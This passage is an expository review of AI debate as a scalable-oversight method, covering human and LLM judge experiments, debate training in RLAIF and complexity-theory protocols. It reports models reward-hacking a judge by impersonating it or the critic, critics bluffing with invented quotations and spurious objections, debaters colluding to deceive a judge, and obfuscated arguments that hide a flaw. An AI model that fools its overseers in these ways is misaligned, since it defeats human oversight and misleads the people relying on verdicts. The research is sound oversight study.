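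Michael et al. and Khan et al. each examined their judges' errors and recorded what contributed to them. In consultancies, the usual problem was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. It contributed to 52% of the consultancy errors in the first study and 74% in the second. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence without waiting for the judge to ask.

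In debates, the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer chose its evidence badly, which contributed to 46% and 67% of the errors. The decisive line in a 5,000-word story is much easier to overlook than the blood report in John Thompson's case, so both sides may miss it even when they have the text. Better debaters should make this mistake less often, but they will also be harder to answer when they argue for the wrong side.

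These studies only partly match the court experiments. None gave each debater a different half of the story, which would have created private information and tested the rest of Block and colleagues' finding. Consultancy is also a poor substitute for inquisitorial procedure, because the consultant is as partisan as a debater. A neutral model that picks out the relevant passages for the judge would be a closer equivalent. Michael and colleagues reply that such a model would first need training to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

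Shared information also helps only if the debaters really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which tested debate on QuALITY and other question sets, warns that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. If both debaters avoided quoting the decisive line, the judge would be no better off than with a single dishonest consultant.

### Answers that no single line contains

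Some questions depend on a story's tone or on how its events fit together. None of the studies gives judges' accuracy on these questions separately, but the reviews of mistakes offer some evidence. According to Khan and colleagues, in 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 14%, it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Judges got 12% of all debates wrong, so difficulty in quoting contributed to errors in about 3% of debates.

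Michael and colleagues blamed an implicit answer for only 4% of the errors in their debates, which is one case out of about two dozen. Their debaters were people and had no fixed number of rounds, so they may have been better at building a case from several passages, but there were too few errors to tell.

Both studies probably understate the difficulty, because they used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer. That must have removed many questions about tone, on which careful readers often disagree. Michael and colleagues doubt that debate can bring out knowledge that rests on a complex pattern or many examples, because a debater may have no short way to justify it.

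Suppose the question is whether a narrator grows more bitter over the course of a novel. One debater can quote four bitter remarks from the last chapters, and the other four cheerful ones. All eight quotations are genuine, but the judge doesn't know which are typical. The judge would learn more from passages taken at random from the early and late chapters.

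## Mathematics, code and logic: answers the judge can see but not easily check

A judge may have the whole problem and a proposed solution but lack the time or skill to check the proof, program or chain of logic. Quoting a passage can't settle the matter because the judge can already see all of the text, so debate helps only if it makes the solution easier to check.

### Maths problems with two paid experts

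In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested people on maths problems from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers. Participants had 60 seconds, gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, the experimenters picked two participants at random to act as experts and showed them the right answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every participant who then answered correctly, and the other earned the same for every participant who answered wrongly. Either expert could lie, and participants knew that the experts had opposite interests but not which one was on their side.

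Participants did better than a control group that worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts, since someone who hears "a" from one and "b" from the other has no way to tell whom to believe. The improvement came from the problems on which both experts gave the right answer. People apparently assumed that two opponents who agreed must be telling the truth, and the expert who stood to gain from their mistakes was honest often enough for that assumption to help them. An AI debater rewarded for misleading the judge would probably learn to contradict the honest one every time, so the judge would never see them agree.

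In another version of the experiment, the experts also gave reasons. Each had three chances to offer a reason or answer the other's, either picking from a list of sound and unsound reasons or writing their own, and participants then read the whole exchange. The experts told the truth no more often than before, and their answers now always conflicted, but participants still did better than those who heard only the experts' answers. The reasons probably helped because people could test them. For example, if an expert says that 4 solves the equation, anyone can put 4 into it and check whether it works.

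*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), a second paper on the same experiments, compared participants with different SAT scores, which ranged from 450 to a perfect 800. When the experts gave only answers, the stronger participants did better than the weaker ones. The gap closed when the experts exchanged reasons, when they faced a fine for lying, or when there was a chance that the experimenters would replace a false answer with the true one. A $1 fine could close the gap just as well as a $15 fine, even though a successful lie could still earn an expert facing eleven participants $4.50. With the $15 fine, that expert would lose at least $9.50 by lying and at most $5.50 by telling the truth.

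The difference between easy and hard problems was more persistent. Some of the fines and checks removed it, but others didn't, and participants who read the experts' reasons still did significantly worse on hard problems. This is discouraging for AI debate, which people want to use for questions they find hard. The time limit may partly explain the difference, because reasons that bear on a hard problem usually take longer to check.

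### Early results with AI judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared AI debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone on nine sets of questions. Three sets hid a text from the judge. Five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and hid nothing. The last combined text with images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

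Debate beat consultancy on all three types of question. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the text was hidden from the judge, and even then it did not clearly help the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. When nothing was hidden, Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than alone, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged debates between copies of itself, was also less accurate than it was alone.

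Consultancy was an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested the model defending the answer it would have chosen. When nothing was hidden from the judge, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge who heard only this model tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some of the right ones. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than five to one, so each percentage point of accuracy lost on right answers cancelled about five points gained on wrong ones. For the weaker judges, overall accuracy was lower with an opponent than without.

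Longer debates did not help, and neither did having debaters choose the most persuasive of four drafts. When judges were told to reason step by step, their accuracy stayed the same or fell. The researchers suspected that weak judges were following their own poor reasoning and ignoring the debaters' better arguments. All these models are far behind current ones, and none was trained for debate, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The results did leave open the question of why a critic would help one judge and not another.

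### Five pairs of models on code and puzzles

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues offered an answer. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. Both then argue for two rounds, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. The judge sees the problem and the solution in every format. The researchers also used the same solutions in each, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the arguments.

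They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set. To solve a puzzle, a model has to work out from a few examples the rule that turns one grid into another, then apply it to a new grid.

Most of the proposed solutions were right, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which gives the two kinds of verdict equal weight. For each kind, the F1 score is

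F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "right", a hit is a right solution that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong solution that it accepts, and a miss is a right solution that it rejects. The verdict "wrong" has its own F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.43. Another judge accepts 70 of the 75 right solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is only ten points higher, at 85%, but its macro-F1 is 0.78.

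The table compares consultancy with debate for each pair of models. The checking rates give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program through an example.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Verdicts that accepted a wrong solution | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
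| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

The three large gains come to about 7 to 11 points in ordinary accuracy. Nearly all of the improvement over consultancy came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. A proposer arguing alone made judges more willing to accept whatever it wrote, and the critic gave them a specific reason to doubt it. Judges seldom rejected correct solutions in either format.

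Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and when the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. Both conditions were true of the three pairs that gained. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, or better by less than a point, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic's opinion to read.

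### An objection the judge checked and one it ignored

One programming problem asks for a program that builds a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. With *n* points, the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. A judge that saw only the program reran the examples given with the problem, which all worked, and accepted it. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself and made up a test with three points and a requested total of 3. The program would try to build that tree, although the smallest possible total for three points is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

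The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection very differently. The critic pointed out that the program failed on an input of 0, for which the right output was 1. The critic wrongly said that the program would print 0, when it would actually print 4, but briefly tracing the code would still have shown that the program was faulty. The judge instead wrote a table that gave the program a nonexistent special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

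Human jurors can fail in a similar way, as they did in Levett and Kovera's experiment. *Expert Evidence*, a summary of research on juries, reports that cross-examination doesn't seem to help jurors notice flawed methods either.

### How far to trust the explanation

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general condition, especially since the researchers identified the condition in those same pairs. Both parts of the condition failed together, so the results can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check. The pairs that gained were also the most capable. The checking rates rely on Claude Opus's labels for the verdicts, which no person tested, though a fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to come from labelling errors.

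A further experiment supports the claim about the critic's advantage. The researchers kept the code debates by Qwen3.5-122B but also used that model as the judge, in place of the original, weaker one. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 after consultancy, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 after debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to about 3 because the new judge could find more of the errors itself. Rewording the original judge's instructions to encourage less suspicion of the proposer also halved the advantage, to 7.3 points. The earlier wording had made the judge worse at assessing solutions without a critic, which made debate look more useful than it was.

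Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. The judge did as well after seeing only the solution and the critic's opening verdict as it did after a full debate, and for the pairs that gained, it reached the same decision in 94–99% of cases. Unlike the critic, two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, did not help the judge. They made no reliable difference for one Qwen pair and reduced macro-F1 by more than five points for the other.

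Debate in these three pairs made judges more accurate than they were with the solution alone, but most of their remaining errors were wrong solutions they had accepted (72% for the large Qwen pair, 96% for Opus and 100% for Gemini). The critics had missed those flaws too. Judges who saw a critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they had mostly adopted its verdicts.

That raises the question of why a developer needs the judge at all. The critics in this experiment could agree with the proposer and were not rewarded for discrediting a sound solution. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post about this research, the researchers accepted that their form of debate is not adversarial. Following the critic is reasonable as long as it has no reason to mislead, but somebody has to check what it says once its reward depends on persuading the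 judge.

The answer key can also be wrong. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a popular set of coding tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. But many of those programs weren't wrong. One task described a series of dates that included both the start and the end. From 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the hidden test required nine. Elasky and colleagues found possible faults of this kind in 57% of the set's 1,140 tasks. Taken at face value, the scores would have suggested that debate badly misleads judges.

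### Training a critic and a proposer together

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies debate for its original purpose, which was training models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts serve as another's reward. The known danger is reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the task well. In judge hacking, the model does this by exploiting systematic errors made by the judge that supplies the reward.

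A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition mathematics as both proposer and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. It voted eight times on whether to accept each solution. If six votes were in favor, for example, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model as a proposer with no critic, and again with rewards based on the true answers. They did not use the true answers to train the debaters, only to measure the results.

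On problems kept out of training, peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between learning from a fallible judge and learning from the true answers. The researchers put the probability that debate reached a higher peak than training without a critic at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had only four training runs with a critic, three without and one with the true answers.

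A gain of two points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth, and the proposer's accuracy fell even as its reward rose. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. In real use, a developer would have no answer key to show when accuracy had started to fall, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

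The proposer trained without a critic learned crude ways to win, such as inserting comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its responses did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it stopped impersonating anyone, and the judge continued to work through the mathematics.

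### The critic also learns to cheat

In early runs, the critic had no word limit. Its objections kept getting longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe long critiques. The researchers prevented this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a short limit also stops an honest critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

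Even with the limit, the critic became less honest during training. At first it often confirmed that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions, as one version of the prompt did, made no difference because it was rewarded for rejections. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers, and these seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

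A weaker judge was easier to fool. When Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to bluff by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the question, and using bold text and capitals for emphasis. Giving the proposer a rebuttal made this judge more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, where a rebuttal had brought no benefit. This fits Fluet and Lanzi's model of cross-examination, in which a reply matters because the questioner can make honest witnesses look dishonest. A reply is less useful if the judge can detect a bluff without it.

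Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic or the judge was limiting debate's performance. They froze the proposer and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to label solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the true verdict. So the model could learn to recognise many of the errors but had trouble getting the judge to accept its findings. This supports Elasky and colleagues' second condition, that the judge must be willing to use a good objection.

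### Why other training results look different

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on an easier set of mathematics problems. The proposer became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to make spurious objections that the judge believed, and judge hacking grew worse during training.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training, which may have pushed the critic towards bluffing. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, a critic can win only five times by finding real errors, compared with 30 times if 70 are right. In the first case, nearly all the reward it could still gain would come from discrediting correct solutions. Easy problems are probably not the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' critics also dominated on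 harder problems until the word limit stopped them. Either the judge's weakness or the critic's freedom to write at length could produce the same behaviour.

The proposer can improve even while the judge is making more mistakes. Suppose the judge comes to reject 80% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. A right solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training can keep favouring right solutions. But a developer who used the judge's verdicts directly, for example to decide which programs to release, would reject most of the correct ones.

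Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* used a cheaper method without training. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and an open-weight model judged them. They then imitated the pressure of training by favouring the solutions or critiques that did best with the judge. The 28 problems came from programming, an earlier set of ARC puzzles, and mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof.

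On the programming problems, when the proposer faced only the judge, selecting for wins made its solutions more likely to win but less likely to be right. Adding a critic stopped this on the programming problems and reduced the damage on the proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques was not measurably better than using ordinary ones. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than any debate.

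This appears to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic, one that did not learn, was no better than no critic. But the two methods put different demands on the critic. Training can teach a proposer a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, while selecting among 50 solutions to one problem can't. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, such tricks seemed to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer has learned to get past it. Arcadia Alignment's result is also too noisy to rule out a small benefit, and the critics in its experiment had to write without thinking first. They sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, by which time the judge had good reason to doubt them.

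### Flaws that a judge can test

A critic can often show a flaw in a program by giving one input and the output it should produce. A judge who could never have written the program can still follow what it does with that input. A wrong answer to a grid puzzle may break a rule that every example follows, and a wrong calculation has a line where the arithmetic is wrong. The judge can check each of these criticisms without trusting the critic. Debate is best suited to questions like these, provided that the critic can find the flaw and the judge carries out the test.

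The judges and critics in these experiments traced programs without running them, and both sometimes made up the results. In the code debates, critics rejected a working program in between 3% and 11% of their verdicts, and many of those rejections included an invented account of what the program did. A developer could prevent much of this by requiring critics to state each objection as a test case and having software run it. Software would then check claims about programs, as it checked quotations from the hidden stories. A critic that claimed a program fails on an input of 0 would lose if the program passed, and merely calling the reasoning incomplete would not establish an error.

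Right answers are harder to confirm. A program that passes on one input can still fail on another, so the judge has to rely on the critic's failure to find a flaw, which means little if the critic looked in the wrong place. In one of Elasky and colleagues' trial debates, about sharing candy among 25 students, the proposer wrongly answered 300. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and approved the answer without questioning how the proposer had interpreted the problem. Some long proofs are even harder to judge because they contain an error that neither debater can locate.

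Before using debate on questions without known answers, a developer can try it on similar questions that have them. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks what the critic says. The developer could also plant false objections among the real ones to see how many the judge accepts. If the judge accepts many, a critic trained against it will probably learn to make more false objections.

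## Long arguments whose weak step is hard to find

Debate could in principle settle questions far beyond the judge's ability, because the debaters can narrow a huge dispute to one small claim that the judge can check. This requires the honest debater to know at each stage which part of the opponent's argument is wrong, and in some long arguments neither debater knows.

### Halving a sum

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. Alice says the total is 50,007, when it is really 50,000. She must also state the sum of each half of the list, and the two sums must add up to her total. She says 24,800 and 25,207. Because her total is false, at least one of these must be false too, and Bob, who has added up the list himself, points to the second. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks a part. After ten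 rounds only one number remains. Alice says it is 57, the judge looks it up and sees 50, and Bob wins.

The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have lost wherever he objected, because all her sums would have been right. Doubling the list adds only one round, so a list of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds.

Irving and colleagues describe using the same method to count the primes up to some very large number, with the judge finally checking whether a single number is prime. The method also works for a long simulation. Alice says what state the simulation had reached halfway through, and Bob says whether the error came before or after that point. The method fails if the simulation involves chance, because a dishonest debater could report a hundred coin tosses, all heads, and no single toss would look wrong.

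Disputes in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value, and the coder defends it by tracing what it does. The reviewer disputes one step, which uses a standard library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

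### What unlimited debaters could prove

In a 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues proved that this narrowing lets a judge who can do only a modest amount of computing settle any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need an extremely long time.

"Modest" here means polynomial: the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in polynomial memory. For each problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge *H* and a polynomial number of turns *n* such that the answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when

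∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = 1

The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". Alice can make a first statement *x*₁ such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on until the judge *H* rules in her favour. Without debate, the judge could settle only the problems it can solve itself, while a single statement from Alice would let it also settle those whose solutions it can check.

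The theorem assumes that both debaters always find their best statement, however much computing that takes. Bob can expose a false count of primes only if he knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted, so he must be able to count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect trainable models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Under the same assumption, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits (zeros or ones) of the question and the debate a judge has to inspect. Suppose the question is what a circuit of *s* simple logic gates will output. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂ *s* bits for the gate's number and three more for its output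 and two inputs. The total is about 23 bits for a million gates and about 43 for a trillion.

Debate can provably settle the problems in PSPACE, and a slightly wider class, with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. No method can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the question. But to keep the judge's reading this short, one debater may have to write a vast transcript, and the other has to find the faulty entry in it. The proof leaves open whether the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

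### Rules that worked, and a trick that survived them

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report experiments in which people debated simple but counterintuitive physics questions. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters soon found ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule that dealt with it |
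|---|---|
| Gave evasive answers and steered away from weak points | Both sides list their claims, and the debate moves on to one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that together suggested something false | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Used vague words and chose their meaning later | Cross-examination |
| Kept returning to the same question | A debater has to give up some points to choose where the debate goes next |

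Cross-examination in this kind of debate is stricter than in court. The software saves a copy of the debater when it makes a claim, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't pick the meaning that best avoids the attack. For human debaters, the researchers proposed questioning a teammate who had read the debate only up to that claim.

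Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring to penalise overconfidence heavily enough to make honesty the better policy on average. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. Under the simpler rule of rewarding whichever debater gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time.

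None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain an error that neither debater can locate. A debater can build one without knowing where the error will be. To defend a false answer, F, she picks a relevant statement, A, that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second, because F is false. Her opponent knows that one of the claims is wrong but can't say which without settling A.

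She can defend each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. Bob could work out which half was faulty in every round of the dispute about the sum, but here he has to guess, so he will reach the false claim in about one debate in 1,024.

Barnes and Christiano constructed arguments of this kind for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments looked much the same, and two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been worked out. When the honest and dishonest sides disagreed about one of the final claims, their estimates differed by at most about four percentage points. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

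Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of holding. The chance that they all hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the argument probably fails even though each step looks almost certain. If each step had a 99.99% chance, the chance that they all hold would be about 0.90. To decide whether to trust the argument, a judge therefore has to distinguish 99.9% certainty from 99.99%. A critic is little help if one step is faulty and the critic can only guess which, because it will pick the faulty step once in 1,000 times and otherwise object to a sound one.

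The honest debater might try to explain why the argument is suspicious. This could work when a dishonest debater argues that a large number has no factors, though it is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater can still claim that each of a series of ranges contains no factor, and the opponent may be unable to say which claim is false. But the opponent can tell the judge that factors are notoriously hard to find, so the failure to find one proves little. In physics, an expert's suspicion may rest only on a feeling, gained from solving many problems, that this is a messy way to approach one, and a layperson can't check that.

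The researchers did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiments don't establish how often an equally capable opponent would miss them. They do show that people can invent such arguments on ordinary questions, without using cryptography. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can reliably establish only what they could write out in full for a fast checker to verify, which is far less than PSPACE.

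### Writing out every step

The first repair, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to do that. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) introduced it in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computing, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing. The judge asks for human judgement only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is.

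Their example is a contract drafted by a language model. One misplaced comma can cost millions, but lawyers can't read every draft that a model produces in training. If the model writes out its reasoning for each passage, an opponent can read all of it and show a person only the step it disputes. The opponent can check every step of a 1,000-step argument instead of guessing where the flaw is, because each step is simple enough for a person to judge and the opponent has learned to predict those judgments.

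Debate assumes that the debaters are good at predicting human judgement and that the full argument is short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the second assumption often fails. An AI model may reach a conclusion in a few steps that make sense only to another model, while a version that people can follow would be too long to produce. For a large program, for example, the coder would have to document how and why every line works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

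### Probabilities in place of a pointed finger

Prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025, still follows only one path through a long argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, and doesn't have to find a flaw. Alice then chooses the part to debate next and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns points for correctly predicting the direction of his errors, and more points for larger errors. In the intermediate rounds, an error is a mismatch between his estimates for the parts and what he said about the whole. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces his estimate.

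Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate was only ten percentage points off. If she breaks that claim up in the same way, he will be at most one point off in the next round, so she gains little from a flaw that she can't find herself.

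But the same rule can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all ten claims are true and she knows it. Bob can still say each is 90% likely and one of them is false. He is completely wrong about her conclusion but only slightly wrong about each claim, so she gains little by correcting him, and she would gain almost nothing if her argument needed 1,000 claims.

Honest provers therefore need arguments that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if

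chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each part changes from its true answer with a probability of at most ε. If a conclusion needs all of 1,000 parts, one randomly placed error is enough to overturn it. Each part then changes with a probability of only 0.001, but the conclusion changes for certain, so ρ is 1,000.

Now suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and 200 of 300 did. At least 50 of those 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4.

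Alice can win honestly, whatever Bob does, if she has at least one stable way to divide up her case and can answer every part correctly. If she is dishonest, Bob can limit her reward using computing power comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable. If no stable division exists, developers lose some true answers but do not have to accept false ones.

"Comparable" here allows for a large factor. The bound on Bob's computing grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each step, so the factor is about a billion for ten parts. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The main theorem in the original preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

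### Random checks instead of an opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the method and removed the restriction to averages. Alice again breaks her claim into parts, but this time she states an answer for each. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

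If Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim, but no more than half do, then she is wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

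In an argument with *d* levels, the chance of catching a false answer in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose there are three levels, each claim rests on 99 others at the next level, and ρ is 4 throughout. The full argument has 970,299 claims at its lowest level, but a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. Running 300 debates raises this to over 99%, and each debate needs at most one human judgement. If every claim needed all 99 of its parts, the chance in a single debate could be as low as 1 in 970,299.

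Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better on the same broken-down argument if it can only ask for human judgements and has no access to the process behind them. Better rules alone therefore won't remove the limit that obfuscation places on debates of this kind. Doing better would require using additional structure in the problem or in human judgement.

Bob no longer needs to know which part is false or argue about it, and a neutral auditor with a computer could make the same random choice. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, removes the opponent and has a single AI model prove its answer to the judge. This works if a small fraction of wrong human judgements would not change the result, or if the judgements follow a certain algebraic pattern. For stable arguments, then, much of the benefit may come from checking a well-chosen sample, though an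 opponent adds more when it knows where the error is.

All of these protocols also assume that the debaters can learn to play well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a separate problem. Their debaters don't know the judge's standards and see only the verdicts. In some of their examples, opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

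A few wrong verdicts can also cause many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause something like 200 mistakes. These are worst cases, so they don't predict how often ordinary training would fail.

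### One misleading fact and three to undo it

A debate can also go wrong without a long chain of reasoning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes the world as a list of facts, some of which determine the answer. The debaters can't lie, but they choose which facts to reveal, one per turn. The judge interprets each fact correctly but doesn't take into account that a debater chose to reveal it.

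If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has turns, the honest debater can reveal all of them and win. If it depends on even one more fact, the judge can end up completely wrong. For example, an honest debater with ten turns can't show that a machine passed all eleven of its safety checks, and the opponent only has to talk about something else. On other questions, the judge stays undecided until the end because every new fact can reverse the answer.

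Some misleading facts take several other facts to counter. Suppose a debater in Damaska's traffic case reveals that a blood sample labelled with the driver's name contained alcohol, but the laboratory had swapped two samples. To show this, the honest debater needs three facts: the time the sample arrived, the name of the other patient and the result of a second test. If each debater has ten turns, with one fact per turn, and every misleading fact takes three others to counter, the dishonest debater can raise ten misleading facts while the honest one can counter only three.

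The judge is more likely to reach the right answer when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, each of which makes the answer more or less likely by a fixed factor. Suppose the odds start even. Three facts favour yes and multiply the odds by 4, 3 and 2. Two facts favour no and divide them by 3 and 2. All the facts together make yes four times as likely as no. If each debater reveals its two strongest facts, the judge will put the odds at two to one for yes, which is too low but still favours the right answer.

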